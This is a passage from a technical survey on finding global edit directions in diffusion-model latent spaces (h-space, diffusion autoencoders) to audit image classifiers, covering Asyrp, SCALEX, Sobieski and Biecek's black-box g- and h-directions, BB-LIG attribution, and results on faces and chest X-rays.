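x_(t−1) = √a_(t−1) · P_t(h_t + Δh_t) + √(1 − a_(t−1)) · e_t(h_t)

The asymmetric reverse process, or Asyrp, uses the edited activations to compute the predicted picture and the original activations to compute the remaining noise. It runs the U-Net twice per step. It is applied only in the early steps, which settle the high-level content, and the later steps fill in detail.

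A small network learns to produce a Δh_t for smiling at each step, while the diffusion model stays fixed. Its training uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. The training loss rewards a change in the picture that parallels the change from "face" to "smiling face", and penalizes other differences. Training on 1,000 pictures took about 20 minutes on three consumer graphics cards.

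A search for global directions needs several of the properties they reported. One is homogeneity, meaning that a Δh_t they optimized to make one person smile also made other people smile. When they applied the same method directly to the noise estimate instead of h-space, it distorted the other faces. Averaging the vectors from 20 random pictures gave almost the same edits as using each picture's own vector.

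H-space also appeared to be roughly linear. Doubling a vector strengthened its edit, and adding the vectors for two attributes changed both. Negative multiples of the smiling vector made people smile less, although training had never included negative multiples. The vectors were also consistent across timesteps, so adding their average at every early step worked nearly as well as using a different vector for each step.

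The evidence for this is mostly example pictures. Kwon and colleagues also asked 80 people to compare edits made with their method, Asyrp, with those of DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole model for each attribute. People preferred Asyrp 95% of the time for ordinary edits to faces, 77% for churches, and 63% for edits that took faces outside the training data, such as turning them into Pixar characters. But preference for a picture is weak evidence of how often one fixed vector has the same effect. Kwon and colleagues still used vectors tailored to each picture and timestep for their best results, because averaged vectors sometimes caused small unexpected differences in unfamiliar domains.

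They also report that their edits changed the main object but seldom the overall style or the things around it. This limitation could matter a good deal in an audit, because shortcuts are often in the style or surroundings, such as the exposure of an X-ray or an object at the edge of the frame. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) suggests that the limitation isn't absolute. In a newer type of diffusion model, pictures by different artists formed separate clusters in h-space at every timestep tested, so h-space does carry some information about style.

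### Ways of finding directions in h-space

CLIP can find a direction only for something the auditor can describe in words. Other researchers soon tried methods that need less guidance or a different kind of guidance.

In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) began with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They generated many faces, saved the h-space activations, and calculated the components separately for each timestep. Several leading components corresponded to pose, smiling, gender and age, while random vectors of the same length hardly changed the picture. On models of churches and bedrooms, the components were harder to interpret, perhaps because those pictures are less neatly aligned than faces. The larger problem for an audit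 is that a classifier may depend on something that varies very little among the generated pictures, so the leading components may not reveal it.

Principal components also tend to miss small, local changes such as closed eyes. To find those, Haas and colleagues used the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how the noise estimate responds to a tiny change in each h-space coordinate. Its leading singular vectors are the directions that change the predicted picture most. They calculated only these vectors, without storing the full matrix, which would be enormous. Moving along these directions opened mouths and raised eyebrows. Each direction came from a single picture but often had a similar effect on others.

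Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models*, used a related Jacobian, from the noisy picture to h-space, and tried to build global directions from local ones. They found a large overlap between directions from different pictures and averaged the closest matches. But an average of valid directions may not be valid for any particular picture, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that their averages sometimes fell outside the set of changes available at a given point.

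Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, learned global directions from the start. Their system picks one of K numbered directions and a random strength, then generates a picture with and without the edit. A second network takes both pictures and predicts the direction and its strength. Directions with clear and distinct effects make both predictions easier, so training the directions and the second network together should favor such effects.

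On handwritten digits, the system at first learned to turn every picture into a fixed, meaningless pattern, which made the edits trivial to tell apart. A penalty on pixel changes didn't solve the problem, so Zhang and colleagues had to add a discriminator, like the one in a GAN, to reject unrealistic pictures. The same problem can arise when the second network is a target classifier and the goal is to flip its prediction, because a search that rewards only the flip doesn't favor edits that are meaningful to people.

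Zhang and colleagues learned a rule for computing Δh_t from each picture's activations, so the vector can vary from picture to picture. The homogeneity that Kwon's team observed suggests that this variation may be small, but a flip rate for such a rule would not quite be the flip rate of a single global direction.

### Directions from labels and from a classifier

When labels are available, the procedure is much simpler. Haas and colleagues found a direction for an attribute by subtracting the average activations of faces without it from the average of faces with it. A few labeled examples were enough to find a good smile direction in h-space, while the same subtraction on x_T needed more than 200 for a similar result. This is further evidence that the noise is poorly suited to finding shared directions.

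They then let a classifier do the labeling. An existing attribute classifier scored generated faces for the 40 CelebA attributes, and for each attribute they subtracted the average of the lowest-scoring faces from that of the highest-scoring ones. The directions were often entangled. To separate them, they used a projection similar to the one Shen and colleagues had used on GANs, which can remove several unwanted directions at once. If v_0 is the original direction and the columns of a matrix V are the directions to exclude, the new direction is

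v = [I − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ] v_0

They measured the effects with CLIP on 100 generated faces, repeating the experiment ten times. For the glasses direction, the average changes in CLIP's scores were:

| Attribute measured | Original glasses direction | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Smile | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Age | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| Gender | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Hat | 0.14 | 0.36 |

The original "glasses" direction changed age and gender about twice as much as glasses. Projection removed most of that unwanted change, but it more than doubled the effect on hats, which became almost as large as the effect on glasses. It also barely reduced the age direction's effect on the glasses score, from an increase of 0.40 to 0.38. Perpendicular vectors don't guarantee independent changes in the picture, because each vector is only an estimate of its attribute and the generator isn't perfectly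 linear. An auditor who uses projection therefore has to measure what the new direction changes.

One could try to audit a classifier with classifier annotation by replacing the attribute classifier with the target classifier. Subtracting the average of the pictures the target classifier scores low from the average of those it scores high gives a single direction for the whole dataset. This direction would probably have a high flip rate, but it can point to a feature the classifier never uses.

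In the toy example with a lung c and a drain s, each +1 or −1, suppose that the two agree in 90% of pictures and that the target classifier is f = c, which ignores drains. The pictures it labels "collapsed" average (1, 0.8) and the others average (−1, −0.8), so the difference is (2, 1.6). Subtracting slightly more than half of that vector flips every collapsed lung in the dataset. In the 90% of them that have a drain, it also moves the drain about 40% of the way from present to absent, and a person who saw the drains fade might well conclude that the classifier relied on them. This happens because the difference includes everything correlated with the classifier's answer. StylEx's AttFind avoided this mistake by changing coordinates and checking how the score changed.

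Haas and colleagues used their attribute classifier only as a source of labels and weren't trying to explain it. They didn't report how the edits affected its predictions.

### What people have used h-space for

Most work on h-space edits images or studies the generator's own biases. *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models* (Jeong, Kwon and Uh, 2024) put the content of one picture into another. *CASL* (2026) used Asyrp as a baseline for image editing, and *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) built a new editing method on it.

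Neither these studies nor those of Kwon, Haas, Park or Zhang and their colleagues use h-space directions to audit a separate classifier. There is no confirmed example elsewhere, though one may exist. *Unsupervised Model Diagnosis* (2024) is a possible case because it cites the h-space paper alongside StylEx and Li and Xu's search for unknown biases, but the citation alone doesn't show that it performs such an audit.

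*SCALEX* (Zeng, Chen and Wong, 2025) compares earlier methods by purpose, and every h-space method it lists is for discovering directions, editing images or reducing the generator's biases. The SCALEX system examines what a text-to-image model associates with a phrase. It gives the model a prompt such as "a doctor", records the h-space activations, and compares them with those for "a male doctor" and "a female doctor".

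A direction trained for a purpose may work at every timestep, but the raw activations that a prompt produces are noisy and change from one step to the next, as *Decoding Diffusion* (2024) also found. Both works use a latent consistency model, a diffusion model variant that predicts the finished picture in one step, and keep only the activations from that first prediction.

For ten professions, Zeng and colleagues calculated how much further the neutral prompt was from the female version than from the male one. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the gap was about zero for teachers and largest for pilots. When the model drew those professions from neutral prompts, CLIP classified 58% of the teachers and 2% of the pilots as women. The general pattern held in a larger model, though a bigger gap did not always mean fewer women. Chefs had a smaller gap than doctors, but CLIP classified only 12% of the chefs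 as women, compared with 45% of the doctors.

SCALEX also grouped the activations for 24,700 captions of food photographs, without a list of suspected biases. One group had nothing in common except square plates, and another had rectangular plates. People looking for a model's biases about food would probably not have thought to check plate shape.

These findings about the generator also matter for audits of classifiers. If an edit that makes a doctor female also consistently changes her apparent age or the background, Zeng and colleagues count those extra changes as associations the generator has learned. That is reasonable in a study of the generator, but in an audit of a separate classifier the extra changes are a source of error, as they were for Denton and colleagues' makeup direction.

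SCALEX depends on the bottleneck, the middle layer of a U-Net. Some newer diffusion models use transformers, which have no bottleneck, and Zeng's team leaves the search for an equivalent to future work.

### Choosing a space for an audit

An audit of a whole dataset needs a code in which one vector can apply to every picture, and from which every picture can return nearly unchanged. The two spaces compare as follows:

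| | Semantic code z_sem | h-space |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 512 numbers | 32,768 numbers at each timestep in a common face model |
| Dependence on timestep | Same code at every step | Different activations at every step |
| Training the generator | Encoder and denoiser together, for each type of image | None, if a suitable diffusion model exists |
| Reconstruction of faces (LPIPS) | 0.011, with the noise code | 0.063, with ordinary DDIM inversion |
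| What edits may fail to reach | Fine detail in the noise code | Background and surrounding objects |

The reconstruction figures come from Preechakul's team, who used the same basic network for both. The h-space figure is for DDIM inversion alone, because h-space doesn't encode the whole image. When Haas and colleagues swapped the h-space activations of two faces but kept the starting noise, features such as gender were exchanged but the backgrounds weren't.

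H-space has the advantage when a good diffusion model is available and training another is too expensive. However, a single direction is harder to define there. With 50 denoising steps, each picture has about 1.6 million activations, and the auditor has to choose whether to use a separate vector at each step or one average vector, and when to stop applying it. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) argues that it is unclear even which part of a diffusion model should count as its latent space.

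A diffusion autoencoder represents each image as one vector of 512 numbers, and a direction is another vector of the same length. Explaining a medical classifier usually requires training the autoencoder first, but the same autoencoder can then be reused for every classifier of that kind of image. Sobieski and Biecek chose this space in 2024 for their g- and h-directions. Some methods from 2026 avoid part of the training by building a decoder on top of an existing, frozen encoder.

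## 2024: finding a global direction from a single image

After obtaining a diffusion autoencoder for a type of image, an auditor still has to find the 512 numbers that make up a useful direction. At the 2024 European Conference on Computer Vision, Sobieski and Biecek presented a method that finds a direction from a single picture, the source image, without access to the target classifier's internals. The method measures how the classifier's score responds to thousands of small changes in the source image's semantic code, computes a direction from those measurements, and then tests it on other pictures.

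### Working without the classifier's internals

With full access to the classifier, one could pass gradients back through it and then through all 250 denoising steps to the semantic code. This takes a lot of computation, and it is impossible for a classifier behind a commercial interface.

Black-box access means that an auditor can submit any picture and read the classifier's output, but nothing else. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2024), in *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, had already produced counterfactual images this way. Their method, TIME, needs a large set of pictures sorted by the classifier's predictions, from which it learns new "words" for a text-to-image model. Sobieski and Biecek replace that set with a single picture, but their method needs a numerical score from each query. If the classifier returned only "yes" or "no", most small changes to the source image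 would get the same answer, and the method would have little to learn from.

The auditor also needs an autoencoder, which has to be trained on images. For the CelebA-HQ celebrity faces, Sobieski and Biecek used an existing autoencoder trained on other faces. For the CelebA faces and chest X-rays, they trained their own autoencoders on the datasets they later used for testing. A hospital auditing a product whose internals it can't inspect would need many X-rays, though not necessarily the ones the manufacturer used.

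### How LPIPS measures a change

The method scores every edited picture twice, once with the target classifier and once with LPIPS, the measure of visual difference in the counterfactual loss. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, built LPIPS on top of an image-recognition network. Both pictures go through the network, and LPIPS compares the activations they produce at several layers:

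s(x, x′) = sum over layers of [ average over positions of ‖w ⊙ (y − y′)‖² ]

Here y and y′ are the two pictures' activations at one position, rescaled to length one. The vector w gives each channel a weight, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Zhang's team set the weights using people's judgments of which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. Even without these weights, the networks matched people's choices 67% to 69% of the time. Plain pixel differences matched them 63% of the time, and people agreed with one another 74% of the time.

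Those patches were 64 pixels wide, and many of the distortions were blur, noise or compression, so the judgments are weak evidence of how different two X-rays would look to a radiologist. LPIPS also averages over positions, so a change in a small area, such as a missing drain, adds little to the distance.

### Sampling around the source image

The search for a direction begins as follows:

1. Encode the source image x. The encoder gives its semantic code z_sem, and 100 steps of DDIM inversion give its noise code x_T.
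2. Draw a random vector δ uniformly from a ball of radius 4 in 512 dimensions. One way is to draw 512 normally distributed numbers, rescale them to length one, and multiply by 4u^(1/512), where u is a random number between 0 and 1.
3. Decode z_sem + δ with the original x_T, using 250 denoising steps.
4. Record the target classifier's score and the LPIPS distance from x.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times.
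6. Train a small network, the proxy, to predict both measurements from the code z_sem + δ.

The noise code stays fixed, so only the semantic code can affect the picture. The proxy has five linear layers, of widths 512, 256, 128, 64 and 2, with sigmoid functions between them. Its two outputs are p_f, the predicted score, and p_s, the predicted distance. Training minimizes the sum of their mean squared errors with the AdamW optimizer, in batches of 128. It stops when the error on held-out samples rises above its average over the last five passes through the data.

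To see how many samples the proxy needs, Sobieski and Biecek generated 28,672 and retrained it on larger and larger subsets. The results stopped improving at about 8,000 samples and were already close to their best with 1,024. They chose the radius by trying values from 1 to 8.

In 512 dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume is near its surface, so about 99.4% of the samples are more than 3.96 units from the source code. The next step uses the proxy's slope at the center, where the proxy has almost no data. That slope is closer to an average over the whole ball than to the effect of a tiny change. This may be an advantage, because an average is less likely to reflect a quirk of the classifier near one picture.

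### The g-direction

The gradient of a function lists its slopes. For each of the 512 numbers in the code, it gives the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases. The g-direction is the gradient of the approximate counterfactual loss at the source code:

d_g = ∇( p_f + λ · p_s )

Standard software calculates this almost instantly because the gradient passes only through the small proxy. Subtracting d_g from the code should lower the loss fastest. Sobieski and Biecek rescale the vector to length one and set λ to 1, the largest value they tried that still flipped the classifier's decision. That value depends on the units of the score, so it may not suit a classifier whose output is on another scale.

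The distance term should have little effect on this gradient. At the source code, the decoded picture is almost identical to the original, so the distance is near its minimum and its slope is near zero. Wang and Ponce (2021) rely on the same fact in their analysis of GANs, *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*. Apart from errors in the proxy, the g-direction is therefore the direction in which the classifier's score changes fastest.

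That makes it the counterpart of the steepest direction in the toy example with a lung c and a drain s, which flipped every picture whether or not the classifier had a dangerous shortcut. The autoencoder may also represent the two features on different scales. Suppose one unit of the lung's code changes the lung by 1, while one unit of the drain's code changes the drain by 3. For the sounder classifier, 2c + s, the slopes with respect to the code are then 2 and 3. Changing the code in proportion to these slopes changes the lung by 2 and the drain by 9, even though the classifier gives the lung twice the weight. How prominent a feature looks in an edit is therefore a poor guide to how much the classifier depends on it.

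### The h-directions

One source image gives only one g-direction. To get more, Sobieski and Biecek use the Hessian, a 512 × 512 table of second derivatives that describes how the slopes themselves change. Near the source code, the loss for a small move δ is approximately

L(z_sem + δ) ≈ L(z_sem) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient and H is the Hessian. An eigenvector v of H is a direction whose curvature can be summarized by a single number, its eigenvalue μ. Moving a distance α along v adds ½μα² to whatever the gradient contributes. The h-directions are these eigenvectors, sorted by the absolute value of μ, so that the directions in which the loss curves most come first.

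The proxy's sigmoid functions matter because a network built from ReLU units, the most common alternative, is piecewise linear. Its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so it would have no useful h-directions. Sobieski and Biecek found that other activation functions worked equally well, but this can't be true of ReLU for h-directions.

Sorting by absolute value also mixes two kinds of curvature. The loss curves downward when μ is large and negative, which is useful for a counterfactual search, and upward when μ is large and positive. The sharpest upward curvature may come from LPIPS instead of the classifier, because the LPIPS distance is at its minimum at the source image's code and so curves upward in every direction that visibly changes the picture.

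Wang and Ponce studied the Hessian of squared LPIPS distance in several GANs. A few eigenvectors accounted for most of the visible change, and for faces, some of these changed head direction, sex or age. The eigenvectors were also similar at different points in the latent space. To measure this, Wang and Ponce took the eigenvectors from one point, calculated how fast each changed the image at a second point, and correlated those rates with the second point's eigenvalues. On a logarithmic scale, the average correlation was 0.93 in BigGAN, which generates images of everyday objects, and between 0.87 and 0.89 in one of StyleGAN's latent spaces.

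If diffusion autoencoders behave similarly, some h-directions may work on a whole dataset because they change any face or X-ray a great deal, and almost any large enough change can flip a classifier. A high flip rate would then reflect the generator more than the classifier. One could check this by comparing the h-directions with the eigenvectors of p_f alone.

The eigenvectors of a Hessian are perpendicular, so Sobieski and Biecek expected them to affect different features. Different directions did produce different edited pictures. But perpendicular directions can still be entangled, as Haas and colleagues' glasses direction was.

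### Applying a direction to new images

The mathematics so far doesn't guarantee that a direction from one picture will work on another. Sobieski and Biecek tested this and found that single g-directions flipped 96% or more of the predictions on faces. They apply a direction d to a new picture with a line search. They encode the picture, then decode z_sem + αd with the picture's own noise code for 128 evenly spaced values of α between 0 and 3. The target classifier scores all 128 decoded images, and the one with the lowest counterfactual loss becomes the counterfactual image.

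All pictures share the direction, but each has its own semantic code, noise code and step size α. In the toy example with f = c + 2s, a picture that scores 3 is 1.34 units from the decision boundary along the steepest direction, while a picture that scores 1 is only 0.45 units away. A fixed step of 0.5 flips only the second picture, and a step of 1.4 flips both but moves the second about three times as far as necessary. Choosing α separately for each picture avoids this problem. The flip rate therefore counts every picture for which the line search found a step that worked, which may be far more than any single step would flip. For a fair comparison, a random direction should get the same 128 attempts per picture.

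For an image that starts with a negative score, an implementer has to reverse the sign of the score in the loss and move the opposite way along the g-direction. The h-directions are eigenvectors, and −v is as valid an eigenvector as v, so it makes sense to search both ways along them.

The line search also tests steps far outside the range of the proxy's data. Each random sample has a length of about 4, but this length is spread over 512 dimensions, so a sample typically moves only about 0.18 units along any one direction. The proxy therefore can't reliably predict what happens at a step of 3, but this does no harm because the line search uses the real classifier and the real LPIPS distance.

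These settings imply the following costs:

| Stage | Queries to the classifier | Passes through the denoising network |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the directions, with 8,192 samples | 8,192 | About 2 million |
| Applying one direction to one picture | 128 | About 32,000 |

After 64 pictures, the line search has used as many queries as the search for the direction. Applying one direction to all 30,000 pictures in CelebA-HQ would take 3.84 million queries, which could be expensive if the classifier's owner charges for each one. An auditor could avoid most of these queries by testing a sample of pictures or using fewer step sizes.

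Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, still classify the method as fast because it avoids repeatedly passing gradients through a diffusion model. They criticize it for having no way to limit an edit to a few features or produce a varied set of edits. They also say it gives one direction per classifier, which overlooks the h-directions. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) rates this method and TIME below methods that use the classifier's gradients on the usual quality measures.

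### BB-LIG: which changes mattered?

A global edit usually changes several parts of an image, and some of those changes may not affect the classifier. To identify the ones that do, Sobieski and Biecek adapted an attribution method, which scores each pixel by its contribution to the classifier's output.

The 2024 work builds on Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The method compares an image x with a baseline x′, often a black image. At each point on the straight line between them, it calculates the partial derivative of the classifier's score f with respect to pixel i, which is the rate at which the score changes when only that pixel changes. The pixel's credit is (x_i − x′_i) multiplied by the average of these derivatives. The credits of all the pixels add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called Completeness,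 and a pixel that the classifier ignores gets zero.

In *medXGAN*, Dravid, Schiffers and colleagues (2022) used a healthy-looking version of the same scan as the baseline, because a black image looks nothing like a medical scan. They trained a GAN with separate codes for anatomy and disease, then gradually changed the disease code to zero. In brain scans, their Latent Integrated Gradients attributed the prediction to only about a fifth as many pixels as the ordinary method did. But their method needed the classifier's gradients and a GAN trained alongside that classifier.

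Sobieski and Biecek removed both requirements in Black-Box Latent Integrated Gradients, or BB-LIG. They move along a global direction until the classifier's predicted probability is close to zero, and use the resulting picture as the baseline x′. Then they decode a series of m pictures, x^1 to x^m, along the way from x to x′. The credit for pixel i is

BB-LIG_i = (x_i − x′_i) / (m − 1) · Σ [ f(x^(k+1)) − f(x^k) ] / [ x_i^(k+1) − x_i^k ]

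where k runs from 1 to m − 1. If a pixel doesn't change between two pictures, that term is zero. (The paper's pseudocode overwrites the sum at each step instead of adding to it, so an implementer should follow the formula.)

The fraction stands in for the partial derivative but isn't one, because it divides the change in score from altering every pixel at once by the change in a single pixel. Each pixel therefore gets credit for a change in score that all of them produced together.

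In a two-pixel example, pixels p and q both fall from 1 to 0 in two steps, and the classifier computes f = 2q, which does not depend on p.

| Changes in the two steps | Correct credit for p and q | BB-LIG credit for p and q |
|---|---|---|
| Both fall by 0.5, then 0.5 | 0 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| p falls by 0.9, then 0.1; q falls by 0.1, then 0.9 | 0 and 2 | 9.1 and 2 |

In the first row, the ignored pixel gets the same credit as the one that matters. Whenever pixels change at a steady rate, each one that changes gets the full f(x) − f(x′), so the credits no longer add up to the change in score. In the second row, the ignored pixel gets over four times as much credit as the one the classifier uses, because p barely moved while the score was falling fastest, and dividing by a small number gives a large result.

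Sundararajan and colleagues show that Completeness also holds for paths that aren't straight, as *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes, so the curved path through the latent space isn't the cause. But Completeness requires true partial derivatives. Estimating them without access to the classifier's internals would mean changing one pixel at a time, with thousands of queries for each picture along the path.

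BB-LIG's maps can still look convincing. Sobieski and Biecek report that when an edit to a smiling face also slightly changed the eyes and a hair clip, BB-LIG highlighted the teeth and the tip of the nose and gave almost no weight to the other changes. Using 128 pictures for each task, they found that its maps were consistently more concise than a simple map of the difference between the original and the baseline. But a map could look concise even if the highlighted pixels don't affect the classifier, because dividing by small pixel changes can produce a few enormous values.

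A better test is to alter the highlighted pixels and run the classifier again. Dravid and colleagues did this with maps of the difference between a scan and its healthy version, replacing the highlighted pixels with the scan's average brightness. The classifier's confidence in disease fell by an average of 0.97 on brain scans, compared with 0.89 for pixels chosen by Grad-CAM, a common attribution method. For the smiling face, one could copy only the baseline's mouth into the original, then only its hair clip, and see which change lowers the score. This takes one query per region. However, a patched picture may look unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and that could also affect the score.

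## 2024: what the global directions did on faces and chest X-rays

Sobieski and Biecek tested their method on faces from CelebA and its higher-resolution version, CelebA-HQ, and on chest X-rays from CheXpert. Other researchers had already trained the target classifiers, which were all DenseNets, a common type of image network. The face classifiers predicted whether a person was smiling and whether the person was young or old. For each task, Sobieski and Biecek used a single g-direction computed from one source image.

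### Faces

On CelebA-HQ, the g-direction for age flipped 96.0% of the predictions and the one for smiling flipped 97.5%. On CelebA, the figures were 96.0% and 97.2%. Sobieski and Biecek also found that the predicted probability fell smoothly as the step size grew. But they plotted only images whose predictions had flipped, so the curves can't explain why the others didn't.

The closest competitor is TIME, the black-box method from Jeanneret and colleagues. DiME and ACE, two other methods based on diffusion models, have full access to the classifier and compute a new edit for every picture. Besides the flip rate, four measures are useful for comparing them:

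- Same person: the share of pairs in which a face-recognition network accepts the original and the edited copy as the same person.
- Attributes changed: the average number of CelebA attributes, such as glasses or a beard, that differ between the two pictures according to a separate attribute classifier.
- COUT: a measure of how concentrated the useful changes are. To compute it, one copies the changed pixels into the original a few at a time, starting with those that changed most, and tracks the target classifier's probabilities. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a high value means that a small part of the edit is enough to change the answer.
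- FID: a measure of how far the edited pictures, as a group, differ from real photographs. Lower is better.

Each cell gives the CelebA-HQ result for age, then for smiling:

| Method | Flip rate | Same person | Attributes changed | COUT | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One g-direction | 96.0%, 97.5% | 99.0%, 99.0% | 4.51, 2.84 | 0.30, 0.51 | 9.5, 7.3 |
| TIME | 89.9%, 97.1% | 79.3%, 96.6% | 4.19, 2.97 | 0.31, 0.63 | 20.9, 11.0 |
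| DiME | 97.0%, 97.0% | 95.0%, 96.7% | 2.10, 2.63 | 0.56, 0.65 | 18.7, 18.1 |
| ACE | 95.0%, 95.0% | 99.6%, 100% | 1.53, 1.56 | 0.40, 0.55 | 5.3, 3.2 |

These results are impressive for a method that uses only the classifier's outputs and applies the same vector to everyone. Sobieski and Biecek's method beat TIME on six of their eight measures for each task. For age, it lost on COUT and the number of attributes changed. For smiling, it lost on COUT and correlation difference, which is meant to stop spurious correlations from making a method look good. All of these measures concern how focused an edit is. The age direction changed about three times as many attributes as ACE did. Some of that is reasonable, since making someone look older may involve both gray hair and wrinkles, but it also makes it harder to tell which change the classifier responded to.

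Small differences in flip rate mean little here. Sobieski and Biecek took the other methods' CelebA-HQ figures from earlier papers, including the 95.0% for ACE on age. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) reports only 63.45% for ACE on the same task.

### Chest X-rays

For CheXpert, Sobieski and Biecek used one g-direction for each of five labels. These included pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), lung opacity (an area that looks unusually white), atelectasis (partial collapse of lung tissue) and support devices (tubes and implants). The researchers also tested h-directions, and combined the weaker ones by keeping the edit with the lowest counterfactual loss for each image.

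| Label | g-direction | Best h-direction | Other h-directions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 91.1% | 86.3% | 66.6% |
| Lung opacity | 91.4% | 81.2% | 62.7% |
| Support devices | 89.4% | 78.7% | 64.7% |
| Lung lesion | 74.7% | 55.2% | 52.4% |
| Atelectasis | 78.3% | 99.2% | 43.1% |

The g-directions did worse on chest X-rays than on faces, especially for lung lesions. This may be because small lesions are stored in the noise code, which these edits don't change, but nobody has tested this explanation.

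In the combined column, choosing among several directions doesn't always flip more images than using one, because the edit with the lowest loss may not flip the prediction. A faint edit that stops just short of the boundary can have a lower loss than a stronger one that crosses it. The line search can also select the fainter edit, so these flip rates may slightly understate how many images each direction could flip.

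For atelectasis, the fourth h-direction flipped the classifier's decision on 99.2% of the images and the g-direction on only 78.3%, even though Sobieski and Biecek describe the g-direction as the most global one. The g-direction is the steepest direction at one X-ray, but it was evidently not the best one for the whole dataset.

One possible reason is that the h-direction changed the X-rays more. On a similarity measure where 1 means no difference, its edits scored 0.834, compared with 0.876 for the g-direction. But the g-directions for pleural effusion and lung lesions scored below 0.80, so the h-direction's edits weren't unusually large. The h-direction probably also did better because it was selected as the best of a batch. A radiologist would have to look at the image pairs to tell what changed in the lungs, because neither number measures that.

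### Changing the source image or the generator

Sobieski and Biecek checked whether a g-direction's success depended on a lucky choice of source image. For each face task, they picked five arbitrary source images, computed a g-direction from each, and tested all five directions on 128 images. For age on CelebA-HQ, the average flip rate was 96.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, or about one image in 128. The averages for the other three face tasks were between 95.1% and 95.8%.

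So the choice of source image hardly affects the flip rate on faces. Sobieski and Biecek did not report this test for X-rays, where it seems more necessary. The 78.3% for atelectasis comes from one source image, and another might have given a much better result.

The h-directions were less consistent. For smiling on CelebA-HQ, the best three flipped 91.4%, 78.1% and 72.7% of predictions, and a combination of 12 others flipped 94.1%. On two of the face tasks, the flip rate gradually fell as the curvature of the directions decreased. On the other two it rose and fell irregularly, so curvature doesn't reliably predict which directions will work on other people's faces.

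Sobieski and Biecek also replaced the diffusion autoencoder with StyleGAN-XL, a GAN, and with ALAE, an older autoencoder. With StyleGAN-XL, the best g-directions flipped 76% of the predictions for age and 92% for smiling. With ALAE, they flipped 71% for age and 98% for smiling.

ALAE's 98% flip rate is slightly higher than the diffusion autoencoder's 97.5%, but its edits were much worse. They changed 5.78 attributes on average, twice as many as before, and the face-recognition network matched only 72.1% of the pairs as the same person. COUT was 0.04, so the changes that mattered were barely concentrated. By flip rate alone, ALAE would be the better choice for explaining the smile classifier, even though its edits often turned the person into somebody else.

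### One direction, different changes

Sobieski and Biecek looked at the pictures and could not find one attribute that the age direction changed in everybody. In their examples, it changed a woman's skin and mouth, but in two men it mainly changed the upper lip. They suggest that the classifier may associate mustaches with age because older people in the photographs have them more often.

The same vector can have different effects because the decoder's output also depends on the rest of the code. A step that darkens a man's upper lip may have no equivalent on a woman's face. Step sizes also differ between people, and a larger step may introduce new changes. A global direction is therefore "global" in its effect on the classifier, which is all the flip rate measures, and the visible edit can vary from image to image.

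In *LeapFactual*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain why such edits tend to mix features. In a generative model trained without class labels, the latent code combines what defines the class with everything else. For handwritten digits, it combines the digit's identity with the handwriting style. They argue that changing the code inevitably changes both. "Inevitably" may be too strong, because Preechakul and colleagues' smile direction left most of the face unchanged. But they used labels for smiling to find that direction, whereas the search for a g-direction uses only the classifier's score and a measure of visual similarity.

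The mustaches could also come from the autoencoder rather than from anything the classifier uses. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that the direction a classifier had learned for youth on CelebA seemed to conflate older age with masculinity. If the autoencoder's code also ties age to masculinity, a step toward "old" may add hints of a mustache even when the target classifier ignores mustaches. The classifier could instead be responding to a slight change in the skin that nobody noticed.

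Sobieski and Biecek averaged the absolute difference between each original and its edited copy over many images. The resulting map for age highlighted the eyebrows, the area around the mouth and the left side of the chin. The map for smiling was more focused on the lips and teeth, which is reassuring because a smile classifier should rely on those features.

The maps are less useful for age, because averaging hides differences between people. Suppose an edit changes the upper lip by 10 units of brightness in half the people and the skin around the eyes by 10 units in the other half. The map shows 5 units in both places, just as it would if the edit changed both by 5 units in everyone. Because the map averages absolute differences, it also doesn't show whether the edit made a spot lighter or darker.

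Sobieski and Biecek used an attribute classifier to compare every face with its edited copy, but they reported only the average number of attributes that changed, 4.51. Those comparisons would provide most of the data for a table of how often each attribute changed, with separate columns for men and women. The table would show whether the same attributes usually changed.

### Different directions, the same flip rate

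The age directions from the five source images flipped nearly the same share of images, but Sobieski and Biecek observed that the edits looked quite different. All of them altered the skin in some way, but their effects on the eyes and chin varied. The h-directions for age also differed in how they changed skin tone, the eyes and the type of glasses.

Sobieski and Biecek see this diversity as a benefit because it gives users several explanations for one picture. They measured it as the LPIPS distance between two copies of the same picture edited with different h-directions. The average distance ranged from 0.191 to 0.320, depending on the task. They say this diversity often exceeds ACE's, but acknowledge that it comes with larger changes and lower overall quality.

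Many directions can work even if the classifier doesn't use a separate feature for each one. Suppose the classifier's score is linear in the semantic code, and every image is 0.5 units from the decision boundary along the steepest direction. The line search allows steps of up to 3 units, so a direction needs to make only one unit of progress toward the boundary for every six units of movement. Every direction within about 80 degrees of the steepest one can therefore reach the boundary.

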